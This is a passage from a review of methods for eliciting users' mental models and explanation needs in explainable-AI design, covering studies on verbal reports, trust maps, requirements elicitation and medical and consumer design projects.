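Most of these techniques rely on people's own accounts, but people overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Block and Ragan quote a description of this "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a theory that seems perfectly clear "suddenly develops gaping holes" when the person who holds it tries to write it down. A data scientist who rates her understanding of a classifier at six out of seven may be reporting only her confidence.

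People who think aloud during a task tend to stop talking when the work gets difficult, which is when designers would most like to hear from them. If researchers instead ask people to comment on a replay afterwards, they can forget their reasons or make up new ones. The same can happen in ordinary interviews, where people may also overgeneralise because they have no replay to jog their memory.

People can also do a task well but explain it badly. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. A designer who only interviewed these people would have recorded their mistaken beliefs and missed their skill.

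Hoffman and colleagues still think verbal reports are worth collecting. They argue that people may not be able to explain everything, or explain it well, but can describe how they understand a system if the researcher gives them enough structure. They suggest asking specific questions straight after a task, such as what an algorithm's main steps are or when it might give a wrong answer.

However, the structure can also teach participants something, because people learn by explaining things to themselves, as the same paper points out. A data scientist who has spent an hour drawing every possible cause of an accuracy drop may well understand those drops better afterwards. Block and Ragan make use of this effect by proposing that people write short entries throughout a session about the patterns they notice and their explanations for them, partly because writing prompts reflection. This helps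 with training, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to record how data scientists normally think, because participants no longer think quite like colleagues who didn't take part.

### An expert narrates, and four doctors fill in a matrix

Two of the studies that Degen and colleagues compared with their criteria show how much it matters whose thinking a technique records and what that thinking is about.

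In the study by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, the expert narrated videos of a system. At the factory, a researcher might film the classifier's screen on a Monday and a Wednesday and play the clips to the engineer who built it. Seeing a run of false alarms, the engineer says that the pictures are dark and that the classifier learned from bright ones. The researcher notes a link from "dark picture" to "false alarm" and asks what else would produce the same pattern. (This is an invented illustration, not an account of their sessions.)

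The technique avoids some of the problems of thinking aloud, because the engineer isn't doing the task and can pause the video when the explanation gets difficult. It also produces statements that someone can check against the system. But it records the expert's mental model of the system. That model could supply the content of an explanation, but it wouldn't show which parts a data scientist already knows, gets wrong or needs at a given moment. For a team designing explanations, this choice of participant is at least as serious a limitation as the timing that Degen and colleagues objected to.

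Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model*, worked with four general practitioners and a model that learns if-then rules from blood tests to identify COVID-19. Each doctor diagnosed four patients from blood values alone, then again with the model's predictions and rules available. The researchers chose two patients the model had classified correctly and two it had misclassified.

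Each doctor then rated seven qualities of the rules, including understandability, accuracy and usability, and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. The doctors also filled in a matrix to say how a change in one quality would affect each of the others and their own trust, choosing from five options that ranged from "inversely high" (−1) through "no influence" (0) to "directly high" (1). These answers became the weights on the arrows of a fuzzy cognitive map, whose concepts are the seven qualities and trust.

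A computer then updates all the concepts again and again with this rule:

Aᵢ(k+1) = tanh( Σ Aⱼ(k) × wⱼᵢ ), summing over every concept j except i

Here Aᵢ(k) is the value of concept i at step k, and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the arrow from j to i. The function tanh maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. Once the values stop changing, the researchers read off the value for trust. A value above 0.5 counts as trust, a value below −0.5 as distrust, and 0 as "ignorance".

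In a made-up example with only three concepts, a doctor finds the rules easy to understand (0.75) but not very accurate (0.25), and trust starts at 0.

| Concept | Start | Arrows coming in | Sum | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.75 | 0.5 from accuracy | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | tanh(0.125) ≈ 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 from understandability | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | tanh(0.375) ≈ 0.36 |
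| Trust | 0 | 0.5 from understandability, 1 from accuracy | 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 | tanh(0.625) ≈ 0.55 |

After one step, this doctor just about trusts the model. After a second, the value for trust falls to about 0.40, and it then keeps shrinking towards zero, because the rule doesn't carry over a concept's own previous value and the arrows between understandability and accuracy are too weak to sustain their values. So a doctor who says that both qualities increase trust, and who rates one of them highly, ends up classified as neither trusting nor distrusting. The ratings set only the starting values, which can affect which stable state the calculation reaches, but the stable states themselves depend only on the weights.

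The real doctors ended up with trust values of 0.81, −0.76, 0.9992 and 0. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that these values match the doctors' behaviour in the diagnostic task. The match is good for the doctor at −0.76, who thought the model made none of the four diagnoses possible, but much weaker elsewhere. The doctor at 0.9992 contradicted the model both times it was wrong, while the doctor at 0 was the only one to abandon a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. The doctor at 0 had drawn no arrows to trust, so the rule could only produce zero. Four participants are too few to validate the method, and the researchers say they need more.

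These maps lack explanation content because of the concepts the researchers chose. A map with "dim lamps", "shadows" and "false alarms" would record how a data scientist thinks about the causes of a drop, and she could draw it before anyone built the new software.

### Whether the methods agree

If different techniques all revealed the same mental model, a team could use the cheapest. Hoffman and colleagues write that there is enough evidence to conclude that different methods can converge. They cite two works, but *Mental Model Assessments* (Evans, Jentsch and Hitt, 2001), a conference paper and one of the two, reports very nearly the opposite.

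In one study, researchers gave 36 people the same twenty terms about driving and had each person rate how closely pairs of terms were related, draw a concept map, and sort cards. A program called Pathfinder turned the ratings into a network, which keeps the direct link between two terms only if no stronger route runs through other terms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the six possible orders of the three tasks.

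Each person's three results had very little in common, and they correlated less with each other than different people's results on the same task did. On average, a participant's card sort was more like other participants' card sorts than like that participant's own concept map. The order of the tasks also affected the results, so an earlier task can apparently change what people produce in a later one.

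The three tasks may disagree because some of them measure mental models badly, or because each picks up a different part of what people know. In either case, a designer with only a card sort can't tell how much of it comes from the users and how much from the cards. Because the researchers supplied the terms, the study doesn't show whether two open interviews, or an interview and an observation, would agree any better. *Team mental models*, a review from the year before, had already said that the best method for measuring the mental models of teams was unclear.

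Rowe and Cooke (1995), in *Measuring mental models*, instead judged measures by how well they predicted performance. With a view to training people to work with complex equipment, they evaluated four measures of what people know about a system. Three predicted performance, and two did so independently, each adding something the other missed. This is the best evidence here that such measures capture anything useful. It also suggests why they might disagree, since two measures can both be useful without being much alike if each predicts a different part of a person's performance.

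Despite their remark about convergence, Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to use more than one method, because success on one task may not carry over to another. They mention a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. To save effort, they suggest eliciting mental models from 10 to 12 representative participants and checking whether those with better models also perform better. If they do, later studies can measure only performance. This shortcut suits the evaluation of a finished system, but before design there is no performance to measure, so a team still has to elicit mental models.

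### Turning answers into scores

After eliciting a user's mental model, researchers have to judge how good it is. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking the user's explanation into concepts, relations and propositions and comparing it with an expert's. Their example, a short explanation of a car's cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. If a user mentions seven concepts and five of them are among the expert's ten, the user has covered half of the expert's concepts, and about 71% of the user's concepts match the expert's. A designer should keep the two figures separate, since gaps and mistakes need different explanations.

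The same group developed three questionnaires for other purposes. Researchers who did not create an explanation use the goodness checklist to judge it, and users who have worked with the system fill in the satisfaction scale. On the curiosity checklist, people mark why they wanted an explanation, for example because the AI's action surprised them. The curiosity checklist comes closest to recording an explanation need, although it requires a system that has just acted.

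Hoffman and colleagues tested the satisfaction scale in two ways. First, they asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of respondents, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. Then eight volunteers used the scale to rate deliberately good and bad explanations of everyday technology. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers call the scale valid, which is generous given that there were only eight raters and the bad explanations contained outright errors. They also define satisfaction as the degree to which people *feel* they understand, so the scale doesn't measure whether people actually do.

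Prediction tests get closer to that question, but the usual scoring is crude. A participant who picks the system's second choice gets the same zero as one who picks the worst option available. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, tried a finer score that other researchers had proposed. It uses the values that an AI agent itself assigns to its options:

Prediction error = | score of the agent's move − score of the predicted move |

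In their study the agent played an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, and the score of a move was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Suppose the agent's move has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, for a score of 40. A participant who predicts a move with a score of 35 has an error of 5, and one who predicts a move with a score of −30 has an error of 70. Right-or-wrong scoring would treat them alike. (These numbers are invented.)

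The study had 69 participants, none with a background in AI, who each made 17 predictions over three games. Of these, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised version. The two groups differed visibly only on the last prediction when answers were scored as right or wrong, but they differed on six with the finer score. The revised version listed the agent's top five moves from the previous turn, and participants' comments helped the researchers work out how this list affected predictions. On three of the six predictions, the game was proceeding much as before, and one of the listed moves was usually a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game, and people who had seen the list were significantly more likely to choose an outdated move from it.

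That is useful to a designer, who could now warn people when the list is out of date, but it is weaker evidence about the score. The researchers identified the six differences by looking at plots, and a more sensitive measure will show more differences whether or not they all matter. They also didn't test whether people with smaller errors worked better with the agent. The score requires an agent that already assigns values to its options, so an early study can't use it unless the team builds a simulation.

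A more basic problem with counting correct predictions, according to Schrills and Franke, is that the count doesn't show which belief caused a mistake. They distinguish three faults. At the factory, an operator might not know that lighting affects the classifier, might believe that it uses belt speed when it doesn't, or might know that shadows matter but think they make it miss scratches, when they make it report scratches that aren't there. A better explanation would correct each fault differently.

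The proposed remedy is to have people reconstruct the system's rules. Participants would look at patient profiles and the diagnoses of a mock-up AI that follows rules known to the researchers. After a set number of cases, they would use menus to build rules such as "if blood glucose is above a certain level and the patient is tired, a diagnosis of diabetes is more likely." The researchers could then count correct elements, missing elements and correct relations.

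The scoring would be exact because the researchers wrote the rules themselves. However, the menus would make missing knowledge harder to detect, because a participant who had never thought of blood glucose would find it listed there. Schrills and Franke present the procedure as a proposal, without participants or results, so we don't know how much this matters.

### Asking people what they need explained

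Most of the work so far is about what people believe. Requirements engineers have instead compared ways of asking people what they need explained, which is closer to what the Siemens group wanted.

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large German IT consulting company whose employees used web-based software for personnel management. The researchers ran two focus groups of six people, interviewed 18 people and surveyed 188. They also varied when participants saw a list of the types of explanation they might need, such as how to operate the software, why it behaves as it does and what its terms mean. Some saw the list at the start, while others answered freely first, then saw the list and added to their answers. The figures below are for the second group.

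| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Distinct needs | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per participant | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per hour of people's time | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| Needs that only this method found | 22 | 105 | 336 |

Interviews yielded the most items per person and per hour, even counting the interviewer's time. The survey produced the longest list, but only 277 of the 895 people who started it finished, and the researchers discarded 89 of those responses as unusable. The focus group did worst, but there was only one group of six people, so one talkative participant could have considerably affected the result.

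The bottom row matters most for completeness. About four in five of the needs from the interviews turned up in neither of the other methods, and none of the three methods came close to finding every need. The researchers conclude that each method brings out a different perspective, but the methods also involved different people, which could explain the differences too. If explanation needs are as individual as this literature suggests, a second round of interviews might also have produced a mostly new list. Nobody checked how far two sets of nine interviews would overlap.

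The interviewees who began by answering freely named 10.7 distinct needs each, and 14.8 once they had seen the list. The second figure includes the first, so it could hardly have been lower. A fairer comparison is with the nine other interviewees, who saw the list from the start and named 11.7, in sessions about four minutes shorter. Asking openly first may well be better, but with nine people per group and no significance tests, it is a reasonable suggestion at most. The participants also already used the software, which wasn't an AI system.

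The number of needs a method elicits is also an imperfect measure of its success. Klünder and colleagues mention a "why-not mentality", in which people asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because saying yes has no downside for them. A method that encourages this would produce a longer list and look more effective.

In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tried use case tables, which could work before there is any software to look at. A use case table describes step by step how a person and a system reach a goal. For the factory, the system might detect a drop in the F1 score in step one and rank the possible causes in step two. Next to step two, the data scientist might write that she wants to know how the system determines which cause comes first.

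Thirteen employees of a German electricity grid company read twelve such tables, six for a program that helps design electrical grids and six for Microsoft Teams, and wrote comments in 40 to 50 minutes. The researchers divided the comments into 173 points and judged that they included 153 explanation needs. Of these, 67 concerned the system's behaviour, 52 how to operate it, 23 specialist terms and 10 privacy and security. Only one concerned the user interface, which the tables didn't show. Two researchers sorted the points independently and agreed on 76% of them (0.72 after correction for chance). This suggests the comments were clear enough to classify, though both researchers were specialists in explainability.

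This works out at about twelve needs per person without an interviewer, which Burgath and colleagues compare favourably with results from surveys and focus groups in other studies. But the same thirteen people reported 105 needs for the grid software and only 48 for Teams, even though the Teams tables had slightly more steps. If the number can double when the software changes, comparisons between studies of different software are weak evidence about the method.

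The larger uncertainty is whether people who read about a step need the same things as people who carry it out. The researchers wrote their tables from existing programs, and participants had long known one of these and could fill in missing details from memory. Readers of a table about an unbuilt system would have to imagine much more. A 2007 study of usability problems, which Burgath and colleagues cite, gives some indication of how much the two groups' needs might differ. Of the types of problem identified, 24% were found both by experts inspecting use cases and by users thinking aloud during a test, 42% came only from the use cases, and 34% came only from the test.

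Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck to work out explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a safety feature that regulations require on trucks. Three used interviews, three brainstormed and two used task analysis, all while thinking aloud. Participants in every group struggled. They disagreed about what an explanation was, drifted towards safety and performance when brainstorming, and couldn't see where in a workflow an explanation belonged.

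These difficulties persisted when the participants wrote down and checked the requirements. During the checks, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anybody. Habiba and colleagues call their results preliminary and attribute the difficulties mainly to the lack of a shared understanding of explainability.

Another likely reason is that the participants were engineers and researchers, and none took part as a driver. The engineers at Daimler Truck had to work out what would puzzle someone else. The grid company's employees had to say what puzzled them about software from their own workplace, after a short introduction to the subject and with a list of categories to consult. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but they fit the case for representative users (C2) fairly well.

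In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for writing identified needs as requirements, based on earlier literature, three interviews with developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. It lists ten properties a requirement should have. For example, a requirement should allow only one interpretation, describe only one thing and be verifiable. They built the guideline into a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests changes.

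Six practitioners wrote requirements in an average of 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it. Everyone worked without the tool first, so practice may explain some of the 26-second difference. Another 18 developers judged the requirements and found no significant difference in quality.

The survey participants had ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what users need. A requirement could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still specify an explanation that nobody wants. One of the tool's weaker drafts required explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but didn't identify which parts people found difficult. Someone would have to ask users for that information, because better wording can't supply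 it.

### Which methods have evidence behind them

Rowe and Cooke found that some formal measures of what people know have predictive value, but those measures were used to plan training on existing equipment. The evidence that different methods agree with each other is mostly negative. Relatedness ratings, concept maps and card sorts gave conflicting pictures of what the same people knew, and none of these studies made the same comparison for interviews or thinking aloud. The agreement between coders in the use case study shows only that two specialists interpreted the same comments similarly.

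Interviews give the most complete results per person and per hour, while surveys collect more needs in total. Use case tables look promising when no system exists yet. Teach-back, drawing and expert narration are established techniques, but designers use them more because they are customary and plausible than because tests like these support them. Fuzzy cognitive maps of trust have been tested in one trial, with four doctors, and rule reconstruction has not been tested.

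A team that has to start early could reasonably interview users one at a time, ask open questions before showing them any categories, and give them a written sequence of steps to react to. It should expect to miss a good deal. It would also have to assume that the needs people name on paper are the ones they will have at work, because none of these comparisons followed participants while they used a system in practice. Burgath and colleagues plan to do so in a software project still under development.

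## Interviews and workshops held before a system was built

Before the Siemens study appeared, several teams had asked people what an AI system should explain and then designed the explanations. Some started when the system was only an idea, and others when the product was already on sale. Two of the projects, both in medicine, nearly meet all three Siemens criteria.

### Three mental models of a fitness app

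Two of the later projects borrowed their process from *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018). Eiband's team worked with the makers of the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, a phone app whose AI sends each user a new training plan every week. The app gave no reasons for its plans, which caused problems. Some users thought human coaches wrote the plans, and rang the customer service hotline to ask those coaches for changes. When the app scheduled shorter workouts so that people could recover, others crammed two or three days of training into one session, which can lead to injury.

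Four university researchers and four people from the company spent six months on the problem. Their process has five stages, and the first three each produce a mental model.

The **expert mental model** is what a user would believe if she knew all the main parts of the algorithm. The team learned about the parts in a workshop with the app's developers, wrote a description and sent it to the developers for correction. Two parts affected the plans most. The app assigns everyone to one of nine performance classes by comparing their workout times with those of similar people, and it alternates hard and easy periods over a twelve-week cycle.

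The **user mental model** is what users believe now. The team recruited 14 active users in a city park, interviewed them and had them draw how they thought the app worked. Most suspected that age, gender and past workout times mattered somehow. None knew that the app sets the performance class from six months of workout times, so that one slow workout changes little. They didn't know about the twelve-week cycle either, which helps explain why some people mistook an easy week for a bad plan.

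The **target mental model** is what users should understand once the explanations are in place, and the team used it to choose what to explain. They wrote 19 cards about parts of the algorithm. On some they wrote only that a factor mattered, and on others they explained how. Eleven people, including former users and people who had never tried the app, sorted the cards by how much each one interested them and helped them understand a recommendation. The four highest-ranked cards were all detailed ones: performance class, workout times, training cycle, and the choice between strength and cardio. The team added these to what users already understood correctly.

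In the last two stages, the team designed two clickable prototypes and tested one with seven active users and the other with nine. Participants explored a prototype while thinking aloud, then answered questions about it. By the team's own marking, all 16 gave correct or mostly correct answers about workout times, 15 about training cycles and 14 about performance classes. Several overlooked the buttons that led to more detail.

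The test shows that people can learn the chosen facts from a prototype when a researcher walks them through it. It is weaker evidence of improvement, because the 14 people in the park had answered different questions. The team also didn't measure whether anyone who understood the training cycle stopped doubling up on workouts, the more dangerous of the original problems.

Nobody asked users to correct the target model. Users helped select its contents, and other users later showed that they could learn it, but Eiband and colleagues report no change to it after the test. By a strict standard, users were also involved late, because the AI was already finished and only its explanations were new. The cards could therefore offer users only facts about what the algorithm already did.

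### When the user model is a list of wishes

*Designing Explanation Interfaces for Transparency and Beyond* (Tsai and Brusilovsky, 2019) applied the process to Conference Navigator, a system that more than 45 academic conferences had already used. The system recommends other researchers to meet, based on similar publications, shared topics, common co-authors, shared bookmarks and geographic distance. The expert model described how the system calculates each of these factors.

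For the user model, Tsai and Brusilovsky invited 89 people who had used the system at an earlier conference to take a survey, and 14 completed it. The survey asked how an explanation could serve seven goals, such as making the system more transparent, trustworthy or fun, but not how people thought the system worked. The researchers condensed the answers into 19 factors, including "shows me the shared interests" and "has a friendly, easy-to-use interface".

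Their "user mental model" is a list of wishes. That makes it more useful for C1 than a drawing of how the app works would be, although some of the wishes aren't explanation content. A friendly interface, for example, was one of the most popular of the 19 wishes, but it doesn't help a designer decide what to explain.

Fifteen graduate students who had never used the system then sorted the wishes into "very important", "less important", "not important" and "not relevant". Tsai and Brusilovsky kept the ten wishes that at least ten students had rated "very important" or "less important". Four more wishes fell one student short. One of these was to see how people are connected, the only wish that had come up under three goals in the survey of existing users. Newcomers may well need different things from experienced users, but with groups this small, one student's opinion could decide what went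 into the target model.

The same students then ranked 25 interface designs, five for each type of similarity. For geographic distance, a map with travel directions got the most first-place votes, 42 against 40 for the runner-up. But the recommender doesn't use travel time, so the winning design could mislead people about how it works. Three students remarked that the directions were irrelevant.

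Preference is therefore a poor test of an explanation. Tsai and Brusilovsky say they still need a controlled study to find out whether the interfaces produce the target mental model. The students in the first study had not validated that model, and nobody had revised it. In their follow-up paper, *Evaluating visual explanations for similarity-based recommendations* (2019), they begin by questioning whether people perform as well with the interface they prefer.

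### Explanations for a cancer test that did not exist

Both of those teams had a working system to ask about. In *AI Healthcare System Interface*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2021) adapted the process to an imaginary tool that would assess a person's risk of breast cancer from a scan and give them the result with no doctor present. They showed participants two commercial breast cancer systems as something to react to.

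The researchers collected data three times:

1. They interviewed six experts, three who worked on AI and three doctors, about what an explanation for the public should contain.
2. They interviewed twelve non-experts about the same thing. Four were sceptical about using such a tool, four were open-minded and four were keen.
3. They went back to the twelve non-experts and had them rate each part of the experts' model from 0 to 10.

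The resulting models are about the explanation itself, including its content, its tone and what people can do with it. They closely resemble what the Siemens researchers later called a mental model for explanations.

Experts and non-experts both wanted information about the disease and the next steps, more detail on request, and gentle wording for bad news. The non-experts also raised matters the experts had left out, such as what would happen to their pictures, whether a health authority had approved the system, and how to book an appointment with a doctor. Larasati and colleagues took these missing items back to the doctors, who thought information about certification was unnecessary if a health authority already recommended the tool, but the researchers kept it in.

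The ratings were less informative than the interviews. Nine of the experts' 13 components got a median of 10 out of 10, perhaps another sign of the "why-not mentality". The lower scores were more informative. Participants gave 7 to an account of how the system works. They gave 4 to adjusting the explanation to the patient's education, because they thought everyone should be able to understand it.

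Larasati and colleagues derived 14 design guidelines (11 required, three optional) from the combined target model. They left out one component, explanations given only on request, because they read European rules as requiring an explanation to always be available. They then built a prototype website and refined it with feedback from designers.

The twelve non-experts rated the experts' half of the target model, and the researchers revised the combined model in response, but none of the twelve saw the final version or the guidelines. The team left the evaluation of the prototype for later. The participants may also not have represented future users well, since they came from the researchers' personal networks and were in their twenties to forties, whereas breast cancer is more common in older women.

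Even so, this project did most of what the Siemens criteria require, four years earlier. Before designing anything, it elicited explanation content from members of the public, got their reactions to a draft and revised it, but it lacked a final check.

### Specialists who edited the record

Oliveira, Braga and colleagues (2023) did include such a check in *Designing XAI-based Computer-aided Diagnostic Systems*. They were working on two disease-screening tools for doctors, one using microscope images of cervical cells and the other using retinal images to look for glaucoma. Five cervical cancer specialists and four glaucoma specialists took part. The research was meant to inform both the algorithms and the interfaces, but the interface had not yet been connected to an AI classifier when the paper came out.

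The team first interviewed the specialists about their daily work. Normally the researchers would then have watched them in the clinic, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this, so they recreated the situation online. Each specialist examined real, anonymised images on a shared screen, marked anything suspicious and gave a diagnosis, thinking aloud while the researchers asked questions.

The researchers needed images to understand the specialists' remarks. For example, when a specialist called a cell abnormal because it had a halo around the nucleus, the researchers didn't know what such a halo looked like, so they matched each remark to a cut-out of the part of the image it described. One researcher then sorted the remarks into categories, and two others checked the sorting.

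Most of the specialists' explanations turned out to have the same structure:

> The [feature] of the [structure] is [warning sign], however, [reason for doubt].

For a cervical cell, this might become "The colour of the nucleus is abnormally dark, however, there are overlapping cells." The second half is optional, but it matters for C1, the goal of addressing uncertainty in explanations, because it explains why a sign that usually points to disease may not do so here.

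The specialists then checked the researchers' work twice. In the first round, they could edit, delete or add diagnostic criteria on an online whiteboard, and the glaucoma specialists also tried the list on several examinations. In the second, all the specialists saw the criteria in a mock-up of the interface, chose between alternative wordings and made further corrections, which the researchers entered on the spot.

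This sequence satisfies most of C2. The researchers drafted a record of the specialists' reasoning, the specialists checked whether it was correct and complete, and the researchers revised it. The paper doesn't report how many entries changed, so we can't tell how much the checks achieved. The same specialists had also supplied the criteria, and others might have disagreed with them. When all five cervical cancer specialists looked at the same image, three classified it as uncertain and two as a low-grade lesion. Both tools were meant for physicians in training as well as specialists, but no trainees took part.

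A more basic objection is that Oliveira and colleagues elicited how specialists explain their own diagnoses, which is a mental model of the task, and assumed that an AI system should explain its diagnoses the same way. This is plausible, since a doctor can quickly check a statement about the colour of a nucleus. But she may also need information that she would not mention when explaining her own reasoning, such as how often the system is wrong about blurred images.

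Such an explanation could also be false. If the classifier had learned to rely on something other than the nucleus, a sentence about the nucleus's colour would be persuasive but wrong. Starting early at least gives the team a chance to address this, because specialists can label the training images with their criteria and engineers can train the classifier on those labels. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, propose a framework in which designers first study people at work and then choose a machine-learning model that can provide the explanations those people need. They illustrate it with an ongoing project in aircraft maintenance.

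### When other people speak for users

Finding nine specialists and getting several hours of their time is hard, so many teams ask more available people instead. In *Exploring Mental Models for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sheridan, Murphy and O'Sullivan (2023) describe a design thinking workshop they held, in which 14 people came up with ways to explain an AI system's behaviour to end users. Degen and colleagues excluded the study because it had no representatives of the target user group.

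The paper's abstract supports that reading. It lists the 14 participants' backgrounds as philosophy, psychology, computer science, AI development and human-computer interaction, and refers to end users as the people who would receive the explanations. The Siemens verdict therefore seems fair, although anybody can be an end user of some systems. For example, the same researchers had published a study of an AI recruitment system the year before, and most adults have applied for a job. The abstract describes ideas for explanations but doesn't mention a working system, a check with end users or a revision.

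For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user experience specialists at IBM instead of end users. The interviewees had experience with users and worked on products ranging from internal tools and systems in testing to mature commercial platforms. The interviews produced the extended version of the question bank that later became the basis of a design method.

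To draft their first list of user questions, Liao and colleagues listed the kinds of explanation that existing XAI techniques could produce and worked out which questions each kind would answer. They then added questions about the system's data, output and performance. Four other XAI experts reviewed the match between techniques and questions. In the interviews, the designers first recalled what questions they could from their users. Then they went through cards showing the prepared questions and said whether users had asked them or might ask them.

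The researchers found 170 user questions in the interviews. The prepared categories covered 124 of these, or 73%, which is respectable for a list that started from algorithms. Of the other 46, the researchers discarded 22 as too specific to one product and grouped the rest into five new forms of question. These additions substantively revised the list, but they relied on what designers remembered. The discarded questions may also be the ones a team designing a particular product would most want.

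Designers can be a good source on what users need from an explanation because they meet many users and see what people do with explanations afterwards. They might also describe these needs more clearly than a user would in a survey. One designer of a supply chain tool said that users need to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. Users can do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

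Still, designers who speak for users can pass on only the questions that users have voiced, so they miss confusion that users never noticed or were too embarrassed to mention. The cards also mix reports with guesses, because a designer who had never heard a question could still say that it would apply.

Liao and colleagues note that product teams often worry that users trust the AI too little, and want explanations that will increase adoption. Users may instead need explanations that make them rely on it less, such as a warning about when to ignore the system.

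The breast cancer study asked both experts and non-experts, so their answers can be compared directly. One AI expert said he had never met an ordinary user who was interested in how the AI works. Some non-experts were indeed uninterested, especially if they had just received bad news, but at least one wanted to know exactly what the system was doing in the background. The doctors made a similar misjudgment about certification. They trusted the health authority to vet the tool, while users wanted to see for themselves that it had.

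*Solving the XAI conundrum* (IxDA, 2023), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a study of 112 developers and clinicians who were building explanations together. The study found three key differences between the two groups' mental models of XAI. The abstract doesn't name them, so designers can't learn from it which differences to look out for.

Practitioners seem to accept in principle that design should centre on users. Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 people from the software industry for *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, and all 19 recommended a user-centred process for developing an explainable system. However, the researchers had given them a list of practices to choose from, and the self-driving car they discussed was imaginary, so they didn't have to pay for the user research they recommended.

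### Showing people explanations on paper

Members of the public often can't answer a question like "What would you want the AI to explain?" because they don't know what is possible. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) therefore showed people sample explanations. Their study, EUCA, had 32 adult participants with no technical knowledge of AI. No AI system existed, so participants read illustrated paper storyboards about estimating the price of a house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, or studying for an exam with a bird recognition tool.

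In the first round, participants said what information they would want for a given purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the AI or finding out whether it was biased. In the second, they had a five-minute introduction to a set of cards, each showing one form of explanation for that task. One card might rank the factors behind a house price, another show similar houses, and a third show how a small change would affect the price. Participants picked and ranked the cards that suited each purpose, and could alter a card or draw a new one.

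The choices depended heavily on the purpose, which designers would have missed if they had asked only which explanation people liked best. The ranking of important factors was popular for almost every purpose, and participants chose it in 143 of 248 cases. Counterfactual examples show what would have to be different for the AI to reach another result. Participants chose them in 18 of 22 cases when they wanted to improve their own result, such as lowering their diabetes risk, but in only 7 of 38 when they were deciding whether to trust the AI.

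The paper cards, used before any software was written, also revealed misunderstandings that no designer at IBM could have reported on a user's behalf. Only seven people clearly understood that a "typical example" represented a whole category, and others took it for a case similar to their own. Seven found decision trees hard to interpret. Participants also tended to assume that the factors in a ranking were independent of each other and caused the result, although neither has to be true.

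Samples can limit the needs people express, because people choose from what is in front of them. The researchers based the cards on existing XAI techniques and left out any that required technical knowledge, so participants had only the open first round and the blank cards to raise needs that no current technique serves. The stakes were also imaginary. Someone pretending to sell a house may be happy to study five kinds of explanation, while a real seller may want only one.

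Jin and colleagues used some of the results to propose new ways to produce and evaluate explanations. They didn't ask the participants or other users to correct the list of requirements.

### How these studies bear on the gap

The table applies the Siemens criteria to the seven studies, with C2 split into its three parts. "Interface only" means that the system already existed at the time of the study, but the team had not yet designed its explanations.

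| Study | C1: explanation content | C2: elicited from target users | C2: validated with them | C2: improved afterwards | C3: before design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only through prototypes | No | Interface only |
| Tsai and Brusilovsky | Partly | Yes | No | No | Interface only |
| Larasati and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: users rated the experts' components | Yes, without a final check | Yes |
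| Oliveira and colleagues | Yes, if doctors' own reasoning counts | Yes, but no trainees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheridan and colleagues | Ideas for explanations | No | None reported | None reported | Unclear |
| Liao and colleagues | Yes, as questions | No | No | Yes, from designers' reports | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for imagined tasks | No | No | Yes |

The medical imaging study weakens the 2025 claim most. Before there was a classifier behind the interface, Oliveira and colleagues set out to elicit specialists' mental models, turned them into a structure for explanations, and had specialists correct the result. The study might still not meet a strict reading of C1, because the specialists described their own reasoning rather than what they needed from a machine. The breast cancer study avoids that problem but fails a strict reading of C2, because no user checked the final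 model.

Neither study is among the eight in the Siemens check, so they don't change the verdict on those eight, but they make it harder to call the whole approach novel. By 2023, other researchers had published every step, and one team had carried out nearly the whole sequence in a single project.

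## How Siemens researchers drafted, tested and revised mental models for explanations

The Siemens group arrived at a procedure much like the medical imaging team's, but only after five studies, published between 2021 and 2025. Each study dealt with a different job, and the researchers changed their method partly because of problems they had run into.

### From building managers to a causal chain

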